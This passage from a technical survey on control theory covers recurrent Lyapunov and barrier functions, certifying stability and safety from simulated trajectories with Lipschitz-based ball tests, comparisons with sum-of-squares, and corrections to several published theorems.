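2. On the ring between radius r and radius ε, V has a positive minimum. Choose a level β below it, and let Ω be the set of states within radius r where V ≤ β.
3. Trajectories from Ω stay within ε of the equilibrium for the next τ seconds, by the choice of r.
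4. Within those τ seconds, each of them reaches a state with V ≤ β. That state is within ε but cannot be in the ring, where V is above β, so it is within r and belongs to Ω. Ω is therefore τ-recurrent.
5. The tube of Ω is invariant, lies within ε, and contains a small ball around the equilibrium. Trajectories that start in that ball never get further than ε away.

The user of the theorem has to check only the returns and doesn't have to compute the tube or the level β. But the numerical guarantee can be weak. For the two-state example with V = |x| and ε = 1, step 1 gives r ≈ 0.029, so the proof guarantees that trajectories starting within 0.029 of the origin stay within 1. The hand-made V gave a radius of 0.236, and the true radius is 0.64.

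The fixed τ is essential to step 3. Let the state be an angle θ on a circle, with dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ. The only equilibrium is θ = 0. The angle never decreases, so a trajectory that starts just above zero goes all the way round the circle and approaches zero from the other side. Every trajectory converges, but the equilibrium is not stable. Let V = 1 − cos θ. Along a trajectory from a small positive angle θ0, V rises to 2 and returns to its starting value after 2·cot(θ0/2) seconds, which is 40 seconds from 0.1 radians and 400 seconds from 0.01. V eventually falls below its starting value from every state except the equilibrium. If the strict condition allowed each state its own return time, with no upper bound across states, it would hold here and wrongly certify stability.

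### Convergence and its rate

A strict RLF over S proves asymptotic stability on S. Stability is already established, so it is enough to show that each trajectory comes arbitrarily close to the equilibrium at some time. The limit set of a trajectory is the set of states that it approaches again and again. Because the trajectory is bounded and keeps returning to S, its limit set is compact and invariant and contains some states of S. Let y be one of these states where V is lowest. If y were not the equilibrium, the strict condition would give a later state on the trajectory from y that is in S and has a lower V. Since the limit set is invariant, it would also contain that state, contradicting the choice of y.

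This result covers all of S, whatever its shape. If S is a box, trajectories from its corners converge too, which an ordinary certificate on the box does not prove. But the strict condition already requires trajectories to return to the box, so the difficulty is now in checking that condition. Like the M-step conditions, the theorem does not make more systems certifiable.

An exponential RLF with a1·|x| ≤ V(x) ≤ a2·|x| proves that |φ(t, x)| ≤ C·e^(−αt)·|x| with

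C = (a2/a1)·e^(ατ)·(1 + K·(e^(Lτ) − 1)/L),

where K is the ordinary Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. At the chosen return times t_n, V has fallen at least to e^(−αt_n) times its starting value. Between returns the containment bound applies, with F at most K times the distance from the equilibrium at the last return. This gives the last factor in C. The factor e^(ατ) covers the time since that return, and a2/a1 converts between V and distance.

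The certified rate is sound, but C grows very quickly with τ, the time by which every trajectory has met the condition. The table gives values for the two-state example with V = |x|.

| Rate α | τ in seconds | C from the theorem | Smallest valid C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.54 | about 350 | 2.03 |
| 0.5 | 6.53 | about 76,000 | 2.99 |
| 0.75 | 16.84 | about 3 × 10¹³ | 5.91 |

This constant is a poor estimate of how far the state may swing out before it settles. The peak distance in simulated trajectories, with an allowance for the gaps between them, is a far better estimate.

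### Any norm will do

In the example, plain distance from the origin works as V although its level sets do not fit the motion. Siegelmann and colleagues prove that this is true in general. Suppose the equilibrium is exponentially stable on S with constants C and λ, and that S contains the ball of radius r and lies inside the ball of radius R. Then for any rate α below λ, V(x) = |x| is an exponential RLF over S if

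τ ≥ ln(C·R/r)/(λ − α).

The proof evaluates the stability bound at time τ. For such a τ,

|φ(τ, x)| ≤ C·e^(−λτ)·|x| ≤ (r/R)·e^(−ατ)·|x|.

Since |x| ≤ R, the state at time τ is within r of the equilibrium and therefore in S. Since r/R ≤ 1, multiplying by e^(ατ) gives the required inequality. The argument works for any norm, as long as C, r and R are defined using that norm.

The designer therefore no longer has to search for V, train network weights or fit level sets, and mainly has to choose τ. For the two-state example, C = 2.99 and λ = 0.5 are valid constants. With α = 0.25, the formula gives τ = 4.4 seconds on a disc, compared with 3.54 seconds in the table. On a set with R/r = 10, such as a long thin box, the formula adds ln(10)/0.25 ≈ 9.2 seconds to ensure that trajectories end up inside the narrow part of the set. As α approaches λ, τ grows without limit.

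The formula cannot certify stability, because C and λ are unknown until someone has proved exponential stability. It does guarantee that if the system is exponentially stable, a designer who keeps increasing τ will reach a value at which distance meets the condition. If the condition fails at one τ, the system may still be stable with a smaller rate or a longer return time.

### When convergence is slower than exponential

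If the equilibrium is asymptotically but not exponentially stable, an arbitrary norm may fail near the equilibrium for every τ. Multiplying the velocity in the two-state example by |x|² keeps the state on the same paths but makes it slow down as it approaches the origin. After leaving a disc of radius c, the state can now take up to about 1.3/c² seconds to return, which is 130 seconds for c = 0.1 and about three and a half hours for c = 0.01. So no single τ works for all the small discs, and |x| is not an RLF. The hand-made V is still an RLF because dV/dt = −|x|⁴.

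Siegelmann and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case. For any ε > 0 such that the ball of radius ε lies in the interior of S, there is a finite τ for which the norm satisfies the strict condition at every state of S outside that ball. By stability, there is a smaller ball from which trajectories never leave the ball of radius ε. Each trajectory from S reaches the smaller ball at some time, and trajectories from nearby states are also in it at that time. Because S is compact, finitely many such neighbourhoods cover it, and the longest of their times can be taken as τ. After that time, every trajectory from S stays in the ball of radius ε. In the slowed-down example, τ has to be about 1.3/ε².

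If the condition holds only outside the ball, it proves practical stability. The ball is τ-recurrent, so trajectories that start in it stay within

ε′ = ε + F·(e^(Lτ) − 1)/L,

where F and L now refer to the ball and to the states its trajectories reach within τ. All trajectories from S eventually settle to within ε′. If the exponential condition holds outside the ball, they approach at rate α until they are that close. In either case, nothing follows about whether they converge to the equilibrium itself.

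The guaranteed precision ε′ can be much worse than ε. For the original two-state system with τ = 2.18, a check that leaves out a ball of radius 0.01 proves only that trajectories end up within 0.34 of the origin. Guaranteeing 0.01 by this formula would require checking the condition down to a radius of about 0.0003. A report of such a check should therefore state both ε and ε′.

For an exponentially stable system, the norm meets the exponential condition on all of S, so in principle a check need not leave out a ball. Checks based on finitely many simulated trajectories still do.

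### What earlier work had already shown

Karafyllis gave similar conditions in *Can We Prove Stability by Using a Positive Definite Function*. They are global and also cover systems with a bounded, time-varying disturbance. V must grow without limit away from the equilibrium, and from each state x it must fall by at least an amount that depends on V(x) within a time T(x). The first version of the result also limits how high V may rise in the meantime, by a bound that depends on V(x) and goes to zero as V(x) does.

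The first version, which includes the overshoot bound, allows T(x) to grow without limit near the equilibrium. It therefore certifies the slowed-down example with V = |x|, since |x| never exceeds 1.57 times its starting value. The bound fails, as it should, for the motion on the circle, where V rises to 2 however small it was at the start. The second version drops the overshoot bound but requires T(x) to stay bounded near the equilibrium. It also assumes that the dynamics are locally Lipschitz and that every trajectory exists for all time.

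Siegelmann and colleagues acknowledge that their strict condition is closely related to this second version. Theirs applies to any compact set S with the equilibrium in its interior, and the returns guarantee that trajectories exist for all time. They describe their other conditions as new, which is only partly right for the exponential one. Karafyllis also proves exponential stability when V lies between two positive multiples of |x|², loses at least a fraction q of its value within a fixed time r, and never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value in the meantime. Then √V satisfies the newer condition with τ = r and α = −ln(1 − q)/(2r), the same rate as in the older theorem. The newer condition has the advantage of containing α, so one can test a desired rate directly.

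The idea that any norm works is also older. Karafyllis remarks that if the equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable, every continuous function that is positive away from it and grows without limit satisfies his first set of conditions. Every norm is such a function, but the time T(x) in these conditions depends on the state. *Computation of Lyapunov functions for nonlinear differential equations via a Massera-type construction* (2016) proves a version in which the same time works for all states. This version holds for any norm and for suitable increasing functions of it, but requires an additional assumption about the system. The slowed-down example shows that some such assumption is necessary.

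Siegelmann, Shen and colleagues (2023) published a first version of the recurrent theory in *A Recurrence-Based Direct Method for Stability Analysis and GPU-Based Verification*. The 2026 paper extends it from sublevel sets of V to arbitrary compact sets around the equilibrium, and adds converse results for norms and guarantees of practical stability. Its main advance over the earlier conditions is that it connects them to recurrent sets and gives an explicit τ. Karafyllis verifies the drop in V through derivative bounds, which require a model and suitable auxiliary functions. With a fixed τ and a norm in place of V, one can test the same kind of drop by simulating trajectories of limited length.

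## Checking the return condition with simulated trajectories

A simulation of length τ tests the return condition at one starting state, but the theorems require it at every state of S. To check all of S, one extends each simulation's result to a small ball of starting states and covers S with these balls. *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation* (Fan and Mitra, 2015) uses this kind of method to prove that no trajectory reaches an unsafe state within a time limit. *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems* (Bobiti and Lazar, 2016) checks the ordinary Lyapunov inequality from samples on boxes. Siegelmann and colleagues apply the idea to the exponential return condition, with distance from the equilibrium as V.

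### Testing one ball

The test needs the one-sided Lipschitz constant L from the containment bound, because two trajectories that start a distance r apart are at most r·e^(Lt) apart after t seconds. For a ball of radius r around a state x, and a rate α to be certified:

1. Simulate the trajectory from x for τ seconds.
2. At each time t, widen the simulated state φ(t, x) to a ball of radius r·e^(Lt). Every trajectory that started within r of x is in this ball at time t.
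3. Look for a time t in (0, τ] at which the widened ball lies in S and e^(αt)·(|φ(t, x)| + r·e^(Lt)) ≤ |x| − r.
4. If there is such a time, accept the ball. If not, split it into smaller ones and test those.

For every y in the ball, the left side of the inequality is at least e^(αt)·|φ(t, y)| and the right side is at most |y|, so the return condition holds at y. Both requirements in step 3 must hold at the same t. The inequality guarantees that the widened ball lies inside S when S is a ball around the equilibrium in the same norm. This guarantee fails if S is a square and the distance is Euclidean, so the program then has to check separately that the widened ball lies inside S.

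In the two-state example, L = 1. Starting from (0, 1), the state is 0.60 from the origin after three seconds. For α = 0.01 and r = 0.01, the widened ball has radius 0.20. The left side is then 0.82 and the right side is 0.99, so the ball passes. With r = 0.02, the ball fails because the left side never gets below 0.99 and the right side is 0.98.

### Balls that grow with distance

As before, the check excludes a ball of radius ε around the equilibrium. A test ball that touches this excluded ball has |x| − r ≤ ε, so it can pass only if r is below ε. If all test balls had the same radius, covering a region of radius R in d dimensions would require on the order of (R/ε)^d balls.

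Further out, the balls can be larger. Exponential stability bounds |φ(t, x)| by C·e^(−λt)·|x|, so a trajectory that starts twice as far away also has twice as much room to spare. Siegelmann and colleagues therefore divide the region into layers with outer radii R, ρR, ρ²R and so on, for some ρ below 1, and cover each layer with balls whose radius is a fixed fraction μ of its outer radius. Every ball in every layer passes if

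C·e^(−(λ−α)τ) + μ·e^((L+α)τ) ≤ ρ − μ.

The layer's size cancels out, so the same μ works for every layer. A longer τ shrinks the first term but increases the second, so we first choose τ long enough for the trajectories to return, then μ small enough to offset the increase in the second term. There are about ln(R/ε)/ln(1/ρ) layers with at most (3/μ)^d balls each, so the total number of balls grows only logarithmically with R/ε.

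For the two-state example with α = 0.01, any disc whose radius is 1.75 per cent of its centre's distance from the origin passes the check at t = 3.1. If R/ε = 100, about 50,000 such discs cover the region. Covering it with discs of equal size, all small enough for the inner edge, would take about 50 million.

The logarithm comes from using cells that shrink towards the equilibrium, not from recurrence, and a check of the ordinary decrease condition can use such cells too. Recurrence allows a free choice of V.

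### The sample bound

Siegelmann and colleagues optimise ρ and prove that the number of trajectories needed is at most

N = 3^(d+1)·(d·e/β)·(2 + C^((1−β)/β))^(d/β)·ln(R/ε), with β = (λ − α)/(λ + L).

Here C and λ are the constants of exponential stability, and β must lie between 0 and 1. For the two-state system, every λ below 1 works with a suitable C, which is 14.7 for λ = 0.9 and 29.4 for λ = 0.95. The table gives the bound for R/ε = 100. Its last column gives the approximate number of discs that suffice when one evaluates the ball test directly, with the same L and a single ratio of radius to distance for all discs.

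| Rate α | λ | Trajectory length in the theorem | Bound N | Discs that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 6.8 s | 1 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁴ |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 12.4 s | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁶ |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 293 s | about 10⁴⁶² | 2 × 10³⁹ |

N is a very loose upper bound. A better choice of λ lowers the first figure only to about 3 × 10⁸. As α approaches λ, ln N grows like d·ln(C)/β², so halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadruples the number of digits in N. For a fixed system and rate, N depends logarithmically on ε, but the constant factor can be too large for any computer to handle, even for two linear equations.

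The numbers in the last column are also far larger than the system requires, almost entirely because of the factor e^(Lt). Two trajectories of this system never get further apart than 1.57 times their initial distance, but with L = 1 the test allows for a factor of 22 after 3.1 seconds and 10¹⁰ after 23 seconds. If the test used the true factor, twelve discs, in two rings of six around the origin, would be enough for each of the three rates, with trajectories of up to 45 seconds.

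Fan and Mitra observe that a bound based on the ordinary Lipschitz constant grows exponentially even for some systems whose trajectories converge towards each other. They instead compute a separate rate for each short piece of a simulated trajectory, using the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of the Jacobian near that piece. They also show that a linear change of coordinates can improve the bound exponentially. In the two-state example the Jacobian is the same everywhere, so local rates would not help. New coordinates could make L negative, but finding them amounts to finding an ordinary Lyapunov function.

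Even in the most favourable limit, where λ is very large and β approaches 1, the bound grows exponentially with the dimension d, as 9^d. For R/ε = 100, the bound is about 10⁸ trajectories in six dimensions and 10¹⁴ in twelve.

### From the test to an algorithm

The program needs τ and L before it can test any ball. For a fixed box, Siegelmann and colleagues simulate trajectories from a grid of states on the box's boundary. Starting on the boundary is enough because any trajectory that leaves the box has to cross it. They increase τ until each of these trajectories has returned to the box or entered the excluded ball. They then take a larger box that contains all the excursions, with a margin for the gaps in the grid, and compute L there from the Jacobian.

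The first grid has 3^d − 1 cubes per layer, and each layer is three times as wide as the one inside it. With a box of half-width 0.7 and ε = 0.01, this gives 40 cubes in two dimensions and 130 in three. For each cube, the program computes the largest α for which the ball around the cube passes and the largest α for which the centre's trajectory passes with r = 0. The lowest of the first rates holds for the whole region. The difference between a cube's two rates shows how much splitting it could still improve the first. The program splits the worst cubes into 3^d parts each until this difference is small at the worst cube or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

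### Bilinear systems: comparison with sum-of-squares

Siegelmann and colleagues compared this algorithm with SOSTOOLS, a standard package for sum-of-squares programming, on small systems with a stable linear part and random quadratic terms. The typical size of the quadratic terms, σ, determines how nonlinear the system is.

| State variables | σ | Rate, trajectories | Rate, sum-of-squares | Time, trajectories | Time, sum-of-squares |
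|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.422 | 0.360 | 8.3 s | 0.97 s |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.442 | 0.247 | 37.9 s | 1.06 s |
| 2 | 1 | 0.336 | 0.223 | 102.6 s | 0.94 s |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.309 | 49.5 s | 54.9 s |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.485 | 0.341 | 88.4 s | 276.1 s |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.213 | 130.8 s | 632.6 s |

The trajectory method certified the higher rate every time. In two dimensions it took between 9 and 109 times as long, while in three dimensions it was slightly faster at σ = 0.1 and almost five times as fast at σ = 0.5. The linear part of the two-dimensional system decays at rate 0.5, which is about the most any method could certify near the equilibrium, so 0.442 is close to the maximum. In three dimensions the maximum is 1. Run times rise with σ because a more nonlinear system has a larger L and needs smaller balls. A higher polynomial degree might improve the sum-of-squares rates but would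 lengthen the runs.

The rates in the two columns certify slightly different things. The trajectory method leaves out a ball of radius 0.01. For the two-dimensional system with σ = 0.3, Siegelmann and colleagues report L ≈ 0.58 and τ = 2.20. With these constants, the formula for practical stability gives a precision of about 0.11, a sixth of the box's half-width. A sum-of-squares proof of exponential decay normally has no such gap. A quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear part could close the gap here, provided it is valid out to a radius of 0.11.

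### Kuramoto oscillators: growing a region

A second algorithm fixes the rate and searches for the region. It keeps every cube that passes the inequality at the target rate and splits the others. Because S is now the output, the program cannot check at the start whether trajectories return to it. Siegelmann and colleagues first grow a tentative region from the inequality alone, then make a second pass to remove each cube whose trajectory does not land inside that region.

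One such pass may not be enough. If the trajectories from cube A land in cube B and the pass removes B, then A is no longer justified, but the program may already have accepted it. A user who wants a proof should repeat the pass until it removes no cubes.

The test case is the Kuramoto model of n coupled oscillators, in which each phase θ_i obeys

dθ_i/dt = (k/n)·Σ_j sin(θ_j − θ_i),

so that the oscillators pull one another into step. The state consists of the phase differences from the last oscillator, which gives n − 1 variables. For three oscillators with k = 10 and a target rate of 1, the run used τ = 1.25, L ≈ 13.3 and up to six rounds of splitting. Siegelmann and colleagues then varied the number of state variables from two to six and measured the certified share of the region of attraction against run time. They estimated the true region by simulating 20,000 random starting states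 for 50 seconds. They conclude that the method certifies large regions on this model, but each split produces 9 cubes in two dimensions and 729 in six, so the number of affordable rounds falls quickly.

This model also shows how pessimistic a single L can be. Near the equilibrium, every phase difference decays at rate k = 10, so neighbouring trajectories approach each other at that rate, but the algorithm assumes everywhere that they may separate at a rate of 13.3. Balls near the equilibrium still pass if their radius is an eighth of their distance from it, because the trajectories return fast enough for the test to use t ≈ 0.07.

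### Learning regions of attraction from recurrent sets

The forerunner of these algorithms, by Shen and colleagues, does not use L. They look for a recurrent set around the equilibrium. Under the assumptions given earlier, such a set lies inside the region of attraction. They start with a ball that is too large, draw random states from it, and follow each trajectory for up to k sampling steps. A trajectory that does not return to the ball in that time is a counterexample. When a counterexample starts at distance |p| from the equilibrium, they shrink the ball's radius to |p| − ε, where ε is now a fixed step size, and continue sampling. If the radius falls below a minimum δ, they conclude that k was too small, double it, and start again from the initial ball.

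A polyhedron with n faces can follow the region more closely. Each counterexample moves only the face whose normal is closest to the counterexample's direction. (The published proof requires every direction to lie within 60 degrees of some normal, not 120 as printed.) For distorted regions, Shen and colleagues use the union of several balls or polyhedra with different centres.

Each counterexample shrinks the radius, which starts at b, by at least ε. There are therefore at most (b/ε)·log₂ k̄ counterexamples for a ball, where k̄ is a number of steps that is always sufficient, and n times as many for a polyhedron. If the current set extends outside the region of attraction, the set of counterexamples has positive volume, so random sampling eventually finds one. With probability one, the updates stop at a set whose interior lies in the region of attraction. But the user cannot tell when this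 has happened, because the next sample could still be a counterexample.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on dx1/dt = x2, dx2/dt = −x1 + x1³/3 − x2, with k = 50 steps of half a second.

| Shape | Counterexamples | Samples | Steps simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball | 14 | 7,024 | 7,935 |
| One polyhedron, 200 faces | 94 | 23,130 | 28,127 |
| 50 balls | 191 | 17,481 | 53,756 |
| 10 polyhedra | 370 | 46,819 | 66,399 |

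Most trajectories returned within a step or two, so each sample took only one to three steps on average. Shen and colleagues stopped sampling once the learned set excluded every state that a separate grid of simulations had shown not to converge. A user without such a grid has only a count of passed samples, which supports a statistical statement. The 2026 algorithms replace this open-ended sampling with a finite cover, but they require L.

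### What can go wrong

An underestimated L makes the test accept balls that it should reject. In the earlier one-dimensional loop, a kink in the policy between 0.500 and 0.501 stops every trajectory that starts above it. If the velocity is −x away from the kink, slopes measured there give an estimate of L = −1. With that estimate, a simulation from 0.45 certifies the whole interval from 0.39 to 0.51 at t = 0.5, including states that come to rest at 0.501. The true L is very large because the velocity changes sharply at the kink, and the interval would fail the test if that value were used.

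Numerical integration adds an error that the inequality does not include. Siegelmann and colleagues use TorchODE, an ordinary parallel solver that estimates its error without proving a bound on it. Fan and Mitra add the simulation error to the distance between trajectories at every step, so the error grows along with that distance. They point to libraries such as CAPD and VNODE-LP, which return sets guaranteed to contain the exact state.

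Measurement noise enters twice, at the start and at the return. If each measured state may be off by η, the inequality becomes

e^(αt)·(|φ̂(t)| + η + (r + η)·e^(Lt)) ≤ |x̂| − r,

where x̂ and φ̂(t) are the measured states, and the membership check needs the same extra margin. For the two-state example with α = 0.01 and η = 0.001, consider balls centred in the direction of 75 degrees, from which trajectories swing out furthest. None of them can pass if its centre is closer than 0.055 to the origin, however small it is and even if the readings happen to be exact.

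A plant that differs from its simulator needs a similar allowance. If the two velocities differ by at most w, the real trajectory is within w·(e^(Lt) − 1)/L of the simulated one, and this distance is added to the margin. With w = 0.001 and no measurement noise, the example's limit in the same direction is about 0.05. A bounded disturbance has the same effect. *Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* (2026) uses a discrete-time bound of this type, which also requires known Lipschitz constants. Such an allowance does not help if the simulator lacks a state variable, such as motor lag, because the plant's future then depends on something not in x.

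If τ is too short, the check can fail, but it cannot produce a false certificate. In the two-state example, some states need 2.16 seconds to return, and with a shorter τ the balls around them fail at every size. Splitting a cube does not help, because one of the new cubes has the same centre as the old one. The user can detect this problem by computing the rate with r = 0. If the centre's own trajectory fails, the user has to lengthen τ or lower α.

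### What "from data alone" assumes

Siegelmann and colleagues describe their algorithms as certifying practical stability from trajectory data alone. The user needs an upper bound on L over all the states that the trajectories visit, but does not have to supply a Lyapunov function. The bound comes from the Jacobian in the bilinear experiments and from a formula in the Kuramoto experiments, so both sets of experiments use the model. *Convex computation of regions of attraction from data using Sums-of-Squares programming* (2025) and *Data-driven approximation of regions of attraction via an LP-based selection* (2026) also assume a known upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The second paper further assumes a small set around the equilibrium in which the system is already known to behave safely.

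Data cannot give this bound without a further assumption. A Lipschitz constant is a supremum over all pairs of states, so incomplete sampling can bound it only from below, as *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also obtains a lower bound from sampled pairs, which it suggests as a simple way to estimate the constant of a closed loop.

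Statistical guarantees for such estimates are weaker than they may sound. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) relies on a theorem that limits the share of sampled pairs that violate the estimated constant. About 3,000 samples bring that share below one in a thousand with 95 per cent confidence, but the few pairs that violate the constant might be the ones that straddle a kink. *DRYVR* (2017) fits a bound on the spread of trajectories directly to simulations of a black-box system. It reports that 15 to 20 simulations typically give a bound that works for nearly all other simulations, and claims soundness only if the bound is correct.

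The algorithms of Siegelmann and colleagues also assume that the user knows where the equilibrium is, can observe the full state, and can start a trajectory from any chosen state, including states from which a real machine might crash. The policy must stay fixed, because retraining it changes both the trajectories and L, and the user must then recompute the whole cover.

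## Certifying safety with sets that need not be invariant

Stability can be proved even if a trajectory temporarily leaves a set, as long as it returns. Returning is not enough for safety, because a vehicle could hit something while outside the set. A recurrent set therefore certifies safety only if another condition rules out unsafe states between visits.

### Returning is not enough

In the two-state example, some trajectories from the unit disc get as far as 1.57 from the origin before they return. They never enter an unsafe region that begins at a distance of 1.6, but some enter one that begins at 1.5. The disc is τ-recurrent with the same τ in both cases, so recurrence alone does not determine whether trajectories from the disc avoid the unsafe region.

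The missing condition involves the τ-backward reachable tube of the unsafe set. For a closed loop with a fixed policy, this is the set of states from which the trajectory enters the unsafe set within time τ. Let S be a closed τ-recurrent set that contains no unsafe state and no state of the tube. Then no trajectory from S ever becomes unsafe:

1. Suppose that a trajectory from S is unsafe at time t′, and let t″ be the last time before t′ at which it was in S.
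2. The next visit to S comes at most τ after t″, and it comes later than t′. So t′ is less than τ after t″.
3. The state at t″ therefore lies in the tube. But it also lies in S, which contains no such state.

When the unsafe region begins at 1.5, the unit disc overlaps the tube. No trajectory goes further from the origin than 1.57 times its initial distance, so a disc of radius 0.95 avoids the tube. Every disc around the origin is 2.18-recurrent, so this disc is a valid certificate. It covers 70 per cent more area than the largest sublevel set of the hand-made V that fits inside the safe region.

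With a fixed policy, one simulated trajectory can test both conditions. The ball test from the previous section must also check that the widened ball does not intersect the unsafe set at any time up to the return, including between the simulator's steps.

A designer does not always need the tube. *Recurrence of Nonlinear Control Systems* (Sibai and Mallada, 2023) extends the bound on how far recurrent trajectories travel to systems with inputs. If the unsafe set is further from S than this bound, no recurrent trajectory can reach it. The bound is F·τ·e^(Lτ), where F is the top speed on S and L is the ordinary Lipschitz constant. For the unit disc it gives about 95,000, while the true excursion is 0.57, so the bound is useful only when L·τ is small.

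### From the barrier inequality to a return condition

With κ(h) = a·h, the standard barrier condition implies, as noted earlier, that

h(φ(t, x)) ≥ e^(−at)·h(x) for all t ≥ 0.

This form contains no derivative of h, so it also makes sense for functions with kinks. In *Generalized Barrier Functions*, Shen, Sibai and Mallada (2024) replace the differential condition with integral conditions that do not require h to be differentiable and lead to the same long-run behaviour. They then relax the invariance of {h ≥ 0} to recurrence, and describe τ-recurrence of this set as sufficient for safety. As the disc shows, it is sufficient only when combined with a condition on what happens between visits to the set.

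Liu and Mallada add control inputs. Their recurrent control barrier function (RCBF) is a continuous function h such that, for some c > 0 and every state x with h(x) ≥ −c, there is an input signal u on (0, τ] with

max over t in (0, τ] of e^(γt)·h(φ(t, x, u)) ≥ h(x).

Here φ(t, x, u) is the state the system reaches from x under u. The rate γ is positive and may depend on the value of h at the state reached. Liu and Mallada mostly use a constant α where h ≥ 0 and another constant β where h < 0.

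If h(x) ≥ 0, the inequality means that the trajectory is in {h ≥ 0} at some time t within τ, with h at least e^(−αt) times its initial value. If h(x) is slightly negative, the trajectory must either enter {h ≥ 0} or reduce the shortfall at rate β, so states just outside the set move back towards it. The safety argument requires only that h be non-negative at the return, so the value of α does not affect it.

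For the two-state closed loop, h(x) = 1 − |x| satisfies the condition with τ = 3. After three seconds, every trajectory is at most 0.60 times as far from the origin as it was at the start. Trajectories that start in the unit disc, where h ≥ 0, are therefore deeper inside it, and those that start outside it but within 1.66 of the origin have entered it.

Repeating the condition from each return makes {h ≥ 0} control τ-recurrent, meaning that some input keeps bringing the trajectory back with gaps of at most τ. If the controller picks a new input signal at each return, however, the return times can accumulate at a finite moment. Siegelmann and colleagues rule this out for a fixed policy, but their argument relies on following a single trajectory. In *Filtering for Liveness*, van Wijk, Ong and colleagues (2026) continue past such a moment by restarting the construction from the state reached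 then, which is still in the set because the set is closed. They also prove that a closed set is control τ-recurrent if and only if, from each of its states, some input brings the system back to the set within τ.

### Signed distance as the function

The function in the disc example is minus the signed distance to the disc, where signed distance is positive outside a set and negative inside it. Liu and Mallada prove that this choice works far more generally. They assume that a standard CBF h exists and that

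- h satisfies its condition on {h ≥ −c}, with κ linear, of slope α where h ≥ 0 and β where h < 0;
- h lies between a1 and a2 times the distance to the boundary h = 0, counted as positive inside the safe set and negative outside.

Take any closed set S that lies in {h ≥ −c} and contains {h ≥ 0} with some room to spare. Minus the signed distance to S is then an RCBF with any rates α̂ > α and β̂ < β, provided that

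τ ≥ ln(a2/a1)·max(1/(α̂ − α), 1/(β − β̂)) + ln(D/d)/min(α̂, β̂).

Here d and D are the smallest and largest amounts by which the signed distances to S and to {h ≥ 0} differ. The derivation requires the last ratio to be D/d, but Liu and Mallada print it in a form equivalent to d/D, which would make the term negative. The first term accounts for the distortion between h and distance, and the second for the uneven gap between the two sets. For example, τ = 2.8 seconds is enough when a2/a1 = 2, α = β = 1, α̂ = 2, β̂ = 0.5 and D/d = 2.

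In outline, the proof uses the input provided by the CBF to drive the system towards {h ≥ 0}. This set lies well inside S, so after enough time the state is deep enough in S again. The shape of S does not matter, just as the choice of norm did not matter for stability.

This theorem cannot certify anything by itself, because it assumes a CBF that the designer does not have. That CBF must also work outside the safe set, and the car's function h = d − v²/16 does not. The theorem guarantees only that the system returns to S, which is larger than the CBF's safe set and may contain states from which a crash is unavoidable. It does simplify the search, because the function follows from S, so the designer only has to find the set.

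### Two readings of the tube

When a controller chooses the inputs, "the states from which the unsafe set is entered within τ" can mean two things. The every-input tube contains the states from which every allowed input leads into the unsafe set within τ, and the some-input tube contains those from which at least one does. At least one allowed input keeps the system out of the unsafe set for time τ if it starts outside the every-input tube, and all of them do if it starts outside the some-input tube.

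Liu and Mallada define the tube by the first reading, which is common in work on collision avoidance. Their safety theorem states that if {h ≥ 0} does not meet the tube, then every input that makes a trajectory from {h ≥ 0} τ-recurrent also keeps it safe for all time. In the proof, they take the last moment the trajectory was in {h ≥ 0} before it entered the unsafe region, and claim that the unsafe region cannot be reached from there within τ. That claim needs the second reading, because under the first, the input in use might still drive the trajectory into the unsafe region within τ.

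A train on a circular track shows that the stated theorem is false. The track is 4 km long, and the stretch from km 2 to km 3 is unsafe. The input is the train's speed, which can be anything from 1 to 4 km per minute, so the train cannot stop or reverse. Let τ be one minute, and let S be the part of the track within 0.5 km of km 0.

- At 4 km per minute, the train completes a lap and is back where it started after one minute, having passed through the unsafe stretch. S is therefore control τ-recurrent, and h = 0.5 minus the distance from km 0 is an RCBF.
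- At 1 km per minute, a train from S gets no further than km 1.5 in the first minute. S therefore does not meet the every-input tube, which runs from km 1 to km 3.

Both hypotheses hold, but no position on this track is safe. With one input, the system returns in time by going through the unsafe stretch, and with the other it avoids that stretch for a minute and then enters it.

With the some-input tube, the proof is correct, but the condition becomes very restrictive. For the train, the tube is the whole track, so the theorem rightly certifies nothing. With τ = 2 seconds, the car from the first section is in the some-input tube when it is stationary 10 metres from the wall, because at full throttle it would hit the wall after 1.6 seconds. A set that avoids the tube has to exclude this state, even though the driver only needs to leave the brake on to stay safe.

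We can fix this by requiring a single input to both return the system to S and keep it safe until then. For every x in S, there must be an input signal u and a time t in (0, τ] such that φ(t, x, u) is in S and the trajectory meets no unsafe state up to time t. The controller can then apply such a signal until the system returns to S and choose another one, so the system stays safe forever. The condition admits the stationary car and rejects the train. It also excludes no set that should qualify, since any input that keeps the system both safe and τ-recurrent satisfies it.

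The two readings agree when the policy is fixed, because there is then only one input. Someone certifying a trained policy in closed loop can therefore use the theorem as stated. The problem arises when a certificate claims only that a safe input exists. Liu and Mallada (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions*, restate the condition on the tube without specifying which inputs it covers. A user of either paper therefore has to check that the same input passes both tests.

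### Computing a recurrent safe set

Liu and Mallada also give an algorithm that searches for S by dividing the state space into cells and simulating sampled input signals from the centre of each. As in the ball test, a margin of r·e^(Lt) lets one simulation vouch for a whole cell of radius r, provided that the same input signal is used throughout the cell. The algorithm has three stages:

1. It covers the unsafe set with cells.
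2. It keeps a remaining cell if at least one sampled trajectory stays more than r·e^(Lt) away from the unsafe cells for the whole of τ.
3. It keeps a cell from the second stage if at least one sampled trajectory satisfies the return condition for the entire cell, with S as the union of the cells still in play.

The program splits each undecided cell into 3^n smaller ones, where n is the number of state variables, and declares a cell unsafe if it is still undecided at the minimum size. Sampling inputs is a sound way to show that a good input exists, because finding one is enough. A cell might fail only because the sample missed the right input, but that error just makes the certified set smaller.

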